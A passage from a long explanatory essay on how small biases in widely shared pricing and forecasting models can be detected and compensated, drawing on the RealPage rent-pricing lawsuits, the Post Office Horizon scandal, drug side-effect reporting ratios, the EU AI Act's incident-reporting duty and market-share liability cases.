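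The White House's Council of Economic Advisers tried to isolate the cost of coordination in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) and found a much larger one. The cost was $70 a month per apartment and more than $3.8 billion in 2023, according to *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*, a summary by the housing group NLIHC. This is not independent confirmation, because the council took its figures for renters' sensitivity to price from an earlier draft by Calder-Wang and Kim, as its *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing* (2024) shows. Those figures have since changed.

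Luke Froeb, Steven Tschantz and Daniel Sokol argue on the news site PYMNTS that Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate is so small because nearly full buildings have little room for tenants who leave a rival, so their owners gain little from coordinating. They add that a landlord may reasonably leave an apartment empty for a while in case a better-paying tenant comes along. This is a good reason not to treat every vacancy as a sign of collusion, but it does not by itself explain why vacancies rose with the neighbours' use of the same program.

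Pooling data could also change rents without collusion, because landlords would know more about the market. In a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) try to separate this effect from collusion.

The lawsuits against RealPage allege that landlords coordinated, but an error in the software's model could produce similar rents. Calder-Wang and Kim, who had no access to the code, list as one possibility that the software underestimates how many renters leave when rents rise. Every landlord who followed it would then charge too much without intending to. Comparing adopters with non-adopters can show that the software changed rents, but not whether coordination or a shared model bias was responsible.

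RealPage's purchase of LRO in December 2017 put over 95% of the software's users with one company, but it had no significant effect on rents or occupancy. LRO kept running separately with its own database, and its customers still used the same model. An investigator who treated the contract date as the start of a natural test would have assumed a change in exposure that had not yet happened.

### How the RealPage cases ended

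Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large landlords in 2022, and the US Department of Justice sued the company in August 2024. The department announced a settlement in November 2025 that did not require RealPage to pay damages or admit wrongdoing, as Rico (2025) reported in *Deal emerges from antitrust lawsuit that alleged landlords used pricing software*. The settlement bars RealPage from using confidential data to help landlords set rents, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. A federal judge in North Carolina had approved the deal by May 19, 2026, when Dixon reported on it in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*.

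In October 2026, a Tennessee court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million between renters and the companies they had sued (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). A group of states is still pursuing its own claims and argues that the federal deal does not end them (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). Because these cases settled, they did not produce a ruling on whether the pricing software raised rents, or by how much.

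New laws may provide better evidence. The law firm Morgan Lewis's briefing *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026) reports that states and cities across the country have restricted software that recommends rents. Economists could compare rents in these places with rents in similar places nearby. They would need to check that landlords had stopped using the restricted software, and account for those who switched to products the law still permits. They would also have to allow for cities probably passing such laws when rents are already rising fast.

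### Why firms run tests and forget the lesson

An organisation benefits from a good comparison only if it remembers the result. In a paper written after a 2026 roundtable on experiments, Chou and colleagues, who work at universities and at companies including Netflix, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that organisations often use an experiment for one decision, usually whether to launch a product, and then lose what else it could have taught them. Their evidence is professional experience, so the paper does not show how common the problem is.

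Suppose the retailer tests the forecast with an extra day added. Shortages fall, but storage costs rise by slightly more, so managers reject the change and record that the extra day had no benefit. They are right to reject it, but they don't record the more useful finding that lorries arrived a day later than the model forecast. Two years later, cheaper storage would make the extra day worthwhile, but nobody remembers the forecasting error.

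Chou and colleagues want firms to record what each test was meant to find out, which measures changed, which users it affected, which version of the model was running and how the result influenced later decisions. They also want records of inconclusive and abandoned tests, because recording only successes and memorable failures gives a distorted picture. They warn that cheap AI tools will let firms run many more tests, and that firms without good records may keep testing similar ideas without learning much.

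The paper's contributors agreed that such records are valuable but disagreed about how much to ask of people. Some wanted people to state a hypothesis or draw a causal diagram before each test. Others thought that busy colleagues would resent the forms and fill them in badly, and that the answers would look more precise than they were. One compromise is to ask for a few details and offer something in return, such as an automatic calculation of how many users the test needs.

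Even a well-kept result can go out of date. In the paper's example, a two-week test of an AI coding tool covers routine debugging, but users then start giving it much larger jobs. Researchers can adjust for tasks that were rare in the test, but they cannot recover the tool's effect on tasks that were absent. Similarly, a delivery forecast tested in a spring without storms has no data on how it performs in them, however many orders the test included.

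### Cost, withheld help and universal use

Firms held back from a good model lose its benefits, but the holdback can be small. If 50 out of 1,000 similar firms work without the model, the comparison is about as precise as one between two groups of 95, because the average for the other 950 is very accurate. Fifty firms are still too few to detect a small effect on a noisy outcome, so the supplier would do better to focus on choosing the outcome than on enlarging the group.

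People may also object that it is unfair to deny someone useful help. The objection is strongest when the benefit is already clear, as with a warning system that prevents injuries. It is weaker when nobody knows whether the advice helps, because the advice may harm the people who receive it. A supplier that cannot update all its customers at once can choose at random who gets the update first, so that some wait longer but all receive it. Once the supplier knows that its forecast is a day short, it should correct the forecast for everyone, even if that ends the trial early.

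Withholding AI advice can spoil a trial if people refuse to take part or, as METR found with developers, hold back tasks they do not want to do without AI. Varying the advice by a day avoids much of this problem because every planner still gets a forecast.

The hardest objection is that a model's effect may change once everyone uses it. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants chose whether to use a pricing algorithm. It concludes that an algorithm can make a market more competitive when only some firms use it and people keep control, even if it encourages collusion when every firm uses it. An early trial of such a product could therefore find lower prices, but prices could rise once every firm adopts it.

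AI suppliers can test whether a new model's effect depends on how many firms use it by varying the share of firms that get it across regions, for example a quarter in some and three quarters in others. If the effect on each firm changes with the share, they have a basis for predicting the effect of universal use. They have to do this before every firm has the model. After that, taking one firm off it shows only the direct effect on that firm, because its suppliers, customers and rivals still follow the model's advice.

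## Which institutions can connect scattered failures

A supplier will pay for such trials only if it has reason to doubt its model, and a few shortages at each of four firms would not be reason enough. Someone first has to compare failures from different places. Nobody had that job at the British Post Office, and connecting the failures there took about twenty years.

### The Post Office's missing money

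The Post Office's Horizon system is conventional accounting software, not AI. The Post Office installed it in 2000 in all its branches, many of them run by self-employed subpostmasters. Horizon recorded every sale, bill payment and delivery of cash. According to the High Court's *PO Group Litigation* (2019), subpostmasters had to balance their accounts every four or five weeks by comparing the cash and stock in the branch with the amounts Horizon had calculated. If the count was lower, the Post Office usually expected the subpostmaster to pay the difference.

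Bugs in Horizon could produce a shortfall when no money was missing. In 2013 the investigators Second Sight reported that one defect had affected 62 branches and a second had affected 14. But the Post Office told the court in 2019 that the claimants' own fault or criminality explained their losses.

Between 1999 and 2015, prosecutors, usually the Post Office itself, brought about 1,000 cases against people who worked in its branches. Only 50 to 60 of the accused escaped conviction and some 236 went to prison, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system*. Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* gives a lower figure of more than 700 convictions, which probably covers only the cases the Post Office brought itself.

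Each conviction seemed to confirm that Horizon was accurate. Many subpostmasters who could not explain a gap had signed accounts they knew did not balance, and they pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a charge of theft. Like the managers Repenning and Sterman studied, the Post Office was creating the evidence for its own belief. Every branch used Horizon, so the Post Office could not compare its results with those of a branch without it.

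### Who held the evidence

A subpostmaster could see only her own branch's figures. Fujitsu, the company that ran Horizon, held the detailed transaction data and a log of known errors, and it charged the Post Office for some data requests. The Post Office knew how many people it had accused, but each criminal court heard about one branch.

The law made this worse because, since 2000, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. Defendants therefore needed evidence of a fault, which Fujitsu held. BCS (2025), the professional body for computing, is among the organisations that want the presumption reviewed, and the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on it in 2025.

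The subpostmasters made the connection themselves. Alan Bates, who had lost his branch in Wales, began campaigning in 2003. In 2009 the magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters, and that November the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance formed. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026) dates the campaigners' High Court victory to 2019.

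That case succeeded partly because of how the court organized it. In March 2017 the court allowed 555 claimants to sue as a group. It then set aside what had happened at each branch and asked whether Horizon could cause shortfalls at all. Because the answer would apply to every claimant, it was worth paying for computer experts and a long search through Fujitsu's records.

The judge found numerous faults in Horizon and ruled in the subpostmasters' favour, as their barristers Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020) explain in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists the bugs and the years when branches experienced them. By then the Post Office had agreed to pay the group £58 million, but most of it went on legal costs.

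Courts began to quash convictions in 2020. In May 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed most of the rest without examining each case, and accepted that this might clear some guilty people.

### What the inquiry has found so far

The government announced an inquiry in 2020. The inquiry gained legal powers in June 2021, including the power to compel witnesses (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025). Its chair, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. He found that a number of senior and junior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". He also found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what they suffered (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was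 accurate, inquiry concludes*).

The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report covers the suffering and the compensation. The other five, on how it happened, will appear together. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams (2026) said in July that he was "still some months away" from finishing, partly because he must first let the people he criticises respond. In mid-November 2026 the inquiry's website still had only the first volume. Police are concentrating on 15 suspects and said earlier in the year that their files might be ready for prosecutors in late 2027 or early 2028.

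By the end of September 2026, over 14,000 people had received about £1.7 billion in compensation, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. In October the government announced an independent investigation into the software that branches used before Horizon. One of these programs, Capture, was probably faulty too. People are much more willing to question other systems once they accept that one has misled them.

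Failures caused by a small bias in an AI model would be harder to connect than those caused by Horizon's bugs. An honest subpostmaster knew she hadn't taken the money, so she had a reason to look for another explanation and for other people in her position. A retailer that loses a few sales after a forecast that was too low already has a satisfactory explanation, such as a storm or a jump in demand.

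### How drug regulators spot a side effect

Drug regulators can connect scattered harms without victims having to find one another. Britain set up the Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. Doctors, and now patients too, report any harm they suspect a medicine of causing, without needing proof, and the regulator looks for patterns across all the reports.

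A drug regulator can't simply count reports of harm. A popular drug will attract more reports than a rarely used one, and the regulator doesn't know how many people took a drug without trouble. Most harm also goes unreported. A 2006 review of 37 studies put the typical unreported share at 94%.

In 2001 Stephen Evans and two colleagues described a way round this, the proportional reporting ratio. It compares the make-up of the reports about one product with the make-up of the reports about all the others:

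proportional reporting ratio = (a/A) / (c/C)

A is the number of reports that name the product, and a is the number of those that concern the harm. C and c are the same counts for all other products.

Suppose a trade body collects complaints about forecasting software. Of 300 reports that name one model, 30 (10%) concern stock-outs. Of 1,000 reports that name other models, 50 (5%) do. The ratio of these percentages is 2, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3.1, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

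The ratio stays at about 2 even if firms report only one problem in twenty, as long as they underreport every kind of problem and every model equally. Calculating it requires other reports for comparison, but not sales figures or data from unaffected firms.

Evans and his colleagues treated a ratio as worth investigating if it was at least 2, was based on at least three cases and passed a simple test for chance. Applying these rules to reports on 15 new drugs produced 481 signals. About 70% were side effects that doctors already knew about, which suggests the method finds real side effects. Another 13% probably came from the patients' illnesses, and 17% needed further investigation.

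A high ratio is still only a reason to investigate. Suppose 150 of the 300 reports about the model concern faulty invoices, which the supplier then fixes. The next 150 reports will include 30 about stock-outs, so the ratio for stock-outs rises from 2 to 4 although they are no more common. News coverage can also inflate the ratio, because firms that read about a problem are more likely to report it.

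Reports also work best for unusual harms. The kind of limb defect thalidomide caused was otherwise so rare that a few cases were enough to raise the alarm. Heart attacks are common, so a doctor whose patient had one while taking the painkiller Vioxx had little reason to suspect the drug. Vioxx stayed on sale for five years, until a randomised trial in 2004 showed that it raised the risk. Stock-outs are also common, so the four firms' problem is more like the Vioxx case than the thalidomide one.

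### When the ratio stops working

The table changes one thing at a time in the trade body's example. The model's true share of stock-out reports is 10% in every row.

| Situation | Reports that name the model | All other reports | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every report names the right model | 30 of 300 | 50 of 1,000 | 2.0 |
| Two thirds of the model's users leave its name out | 10 of 100 | 70 of 1,200 | 1.7 |
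| The other models have the same bias | 30 of 300 | 100 of 1,000 | 1.0 |
| Nearly all reports name the model | 129 of 1,290 | 0 or 1 of 10 | none, or 1.0 |
| No report names any model | unknown | unknown | none |

In the second row, the unlabelled reports end up in the comparison group and make it look worse. The ratio falls only to 1.7, but the confidence interval now includes 1, and the signal fails Evans's test for chance.

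When nearly everyone uses one model, only ten reports are left to compare it with. If 5% of reports about other models concern stock-outs, there's a 60% chance that none of the ten will, and calculating the ratio would then mean dividing by zero. If one does, the ratio is exactly 1. This is Rose's problem again, and more reports about the dominant model can't bring the ratio to 2.

The trade body could compare the model with its earlier versions, but only if firms record which version they used. A planner filling in a form about a stock-out has little reason to mention a forecast she read two weeks earlier, so the software would have to add the model's name and version automatically.

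### The EU's duty to report serious incidents

The European Union's AI Act, a law of 2024, will oblige some AI suppliers to report harm. Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score people for credit or rank emergency patients. They have to tell the national authority about any serious incident, which the Act defines as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to:

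- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after it or the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement, meaning a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several countries. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It then has to investigate, and it must tell the authority before altering the system in ways that could affect a later study of the causes.

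The duty was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but amendments that came into force on 27 July postponed the rules for high-risk systems. In practice the duty will begin on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

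The four firms' delivery forecast would not trigger Article 73 because ordering stock is not on the list of high-risk uses. Even if it were, no single shortage would be serious enough to trigger it.

Errors can go unreported even when the harm is grave. Suppose a model that ranks emergency patients slightly understates how urgent some cases are. Of the patients it ranks in a year, 2,100 die, and 100 of them would have lived if the model had been right. A provider that reviews the deaths one at a time will see, in each case, a patient who was already very ill and a 1-in-21 chance that a correct ranking would have saved them. The Act gives no figure for a "reasonable likelihood", and most providers would probably decide that 1 in 21 is too low. A provider that compares total deaths with those under another model could establish that its system killed about 100 people, without being able to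 name any of them. It ought to report that, but the deadlines run from a single incident, and the Act doesn't say when a pattern counts as an incident.

Small errors are most likely to count as serious incidents when they break a law protecting fundamental rights, because that part of the definition sets no minimum harm. A hiring model that marks women down by half a point could qualify even if nobody could show that any particular woman lost a job because of it.

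EU medical device law has a better rule for catching small errors. Manufacturers must report a statistically significant rise in non-serious incidents if it could change the balance between the device's benefits and risks. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor how those systems perform in use, so the data for a similar rule should exist. But a rule about rises would miss an error present from the first day. To catch such an error, the provider would need a standard to compare the results with.

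### Databases and crash investigators

The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative, collects public accounts of harm involving AI, mostly news stories. Its editors group accounts of the same event and record who developed the system, who used it and who was harmed. Anyone can then see that similar failures happened elsewhere. Knowing this would have helped the subpostmasters, because the Post Office's helpline told many of them that nobody else was having problems.

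An AI incident database would not help the four firms. Newspapers don't report that a shop ran out of kettles, and an event that nobody connects with AI will not reach the database. It also records only failures, so nobody can use it to calculate how often a model fails.

Air accident investigators go further because they can examine the evidence themselves. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, and much of the early discussion concerned the airline's maintenance and pilots. In March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia. Within three days, satellite tracking showed that the two aircraft had followed similar paths, and regulators around the world grounded the model. Investigators traced both crashes, which killed 346 people, to flight-control software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. In the United States, courts can't use the official accident report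 as evidence in a claim for damages, so witnesses have less reason to hold back.

An investigator with similar powers could examine how 700 AI agents came to take part in one attack, but would have no reason to visit the retailer, whose losses would never be large enough to justify an inquiry.

Reid and colleagues look for risks that no existing actor is responsible for, including some that neither single organisations nor voluntary groups can deal with. A small bias spread across many firms seems to be one of these risks, because each firm has only a few harmless-looking records and the model's supplier has little incentive to ask for them. Tomašev and colleagues propose several layers of safeguards for markets of AI agents, and the layers work well together only if they fail for different reasons. An incident database that sorted its reports with the same model the firms use would lose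 that protection.

Collecting all results may be more useful than collecting only failures. Bank regulators have done this since the 1990s. Under the Basel rules, a bank that uses its own model to calculate trading risk compares each day's forecast of how much it could lose with what it did lose. Losses should exceed a good model's forecast on two or three days out of 250. If they exceed it on ten or more, the supervisor presumes the model is faulty, and the bank must hold more capital.

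The same check would show that the model's delivery forecasts are a day short. If the forecasts were right on average, about 18 of the retailer's 36 deliveries a year would arrive later than forecast, and chance would rarely move that count by more than six. With forecasts a day short, about 30 would arrive later than forecast if deliveries typically vary by a day either way. Unlike the reporting ratio, this check needs no other model for comparison. A trade association could run it with only the forecast and actual dates of each delivery, without the price or sales information that firms would be more reluctant to share.

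### Why small added risks fail in court

Firms that learned of the error might want compensation. In a civil case, a claimant generally has to show a probability above 50% that the defendant's fault caused her loss. If she succeeds, she recovers the whole loss, and otherwise she gets nothing.

In the example of a million orders, a bias raised the number of failures from 20,000 to 21,000. If nothing distinguishes one failed order from another and the bias never prevents a failure, the chance that it caused any given failure is 4.8%. That is too low for any of the 21,000 claims to succeed, although the supplier certainly caused 1,000 of the losses. A court could instead award damages in proportion to the probability. The table compares the two rules, assuming each failure costs £1,000.

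| Failures with the bias (20,000 without it) | Losses the bias caused | Chance in each case | Supplier pays if courts require more than 50% | Supplier pays in proportion to the chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21,000 | £1 million | 4.8% | nothing | £1 million |
| 30,000 | £10 million | 33% | nothing | £10 million |
| 60,000 | £40 million | 67% | £60 million | £40 million |

Under the usual rule, the supplier pays too little until the bias doubles the failures and too much after that. A supplier that wanted to limit its costs would have no legal reason to correct a bias that raised failures by 50%.

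Joining the cases together doesn't remove the problem. In *XYZ v Schering* (2002), a group of women claimed in the High Court in London that newer contraceptive pills had given them blood clots. Both sides accepted that the claims would fail unless the newer pills had at least doubled the risk compared with older ones. The judge found that the risk was about 1.7 times as high, which would make the newer pill the cause of roughly 41% of its users' clots, and the women lost. The subpostmasters' group claim never reached this problem, because the judge had to decide only whether Horizon could cause shortfalls, and the Post Office settled before any court ruled on what had caused each claimant's losses.

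### Market-share liability

The Supreme Court of California dealt with a related problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). For about thirty years, American doctors had prescribed DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriages. Some daughters of women who took it developed cancer a decade or more after birth. Judith Sindell was one of them, but she couldn't tell which company had made her mother's pills. Around 200 companies had sold the drug using the same formula, and the records no longer existed.

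Under the normal rule she would have lost against every company. The court decided, by four votes to three, that if she sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken, each would have to prove that it could not have made the pills her mother took. Any company that could not prove this would pay damages in proportion to its share of the market.

This is roughly fair. If every company's version of a drug is equally dangerous, a company that sold 30% of it caused about 30% of the cancers. It can't know which ones, but if it pays 30% of the damages in every case, it pays for roughly the harm it did overall.

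Market-share liability addresses cases like Sindell's, in which the plaintiff knew that DES had caused her cancer but not who had made it. It was not designed for the four firms, which know who supplies their forecasts but not which of their losses the forecasts caused. American courts faced a problem like the firms' in the litigation over Agent Orange, a herbicide used in the Vietnam War, when veterans fell ill with diseases that also occur without it. The manufacturers settled in 1984 for $180 million, so no court had to decide who had caused which illness.

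### Should courts extend it to AI?

Some AI cases would resemble *Sindell*. Suppose a warehouse used forecasts from three suppliers over several years without recording which forecast it used for each order. If all three suppliers resold the same model under different names, their products would be as alike as the DES pills, and dividing the loss by market share would make sense. The rule would also give suppliers a reason to keep records, because a supplier that could show it had not provided the forecast would pay nothing.

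The argument for market-share liability is much weaker when the models differ. If three suppliers have 50%, 30% and 20% of the market and only the largest has a biased model, the other two would pay half of the damages for an error they didn't make, so they would gain little from making their own forecasts more accurate. Kim and colleagues found that models often choose the same wrong answer, but 60% agreement on the questions both models get wrong is far from an identical formula. Sindell could not have recovered the lost records, whereas AI suppliers can easily record their model's name and version. It would be simpler to require that record by law and to presume against a supplier that can't produce it.

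Proportional damages would fit a shared bias better, because the supplier in the first row of the table would pay an amount equal to the harm. Opponents can reasonably reply that 20,000 of the 21,000 payments would go to firms the bias never hurt, and that a firm it did hurt would get about £48 for a loss of £1,000. No one would sue over £48, so the claims would have to be collective, and lawyers could take much of the money, as they did from the subpostmasters' settlement. The supplier would also object to paying for the losses its model caused without getting credit for those it prevented. Courts would need a reliable estimate of the excess losses, which depends on the comparisons that are hardest to make when nearly everyone uses the model.

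A public regulator could avoid some of this by fining the supplier for the total excess, or by ordering it to correct the model, without attributing individual losses. It would still need the estimate to set a fair fine, but to order a correction it would only need to show that the forecasts are a day short.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, eases the claimant's burden of proof without removing it. If a supplier refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that its product was defective. If the technology makes causation too difficult to prove, the court can presume causation, but only if the claimant shows that a causal link is likely. These rules would have helped someone in a subpostmaster's position, facing a company that held all the records, but they would do little for a claimant whose chance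 of having been harmed by the model is 4.8%. The directive also compensates only individuals, so the four firms would have to rely on their contracts. If the supplier promised forecasts accurate to within half a day on average, the firms could prove a breach from arrival dates alone. They could also agree on a refund in advance, so that nobody had to work out which shortages the missing day had caused.
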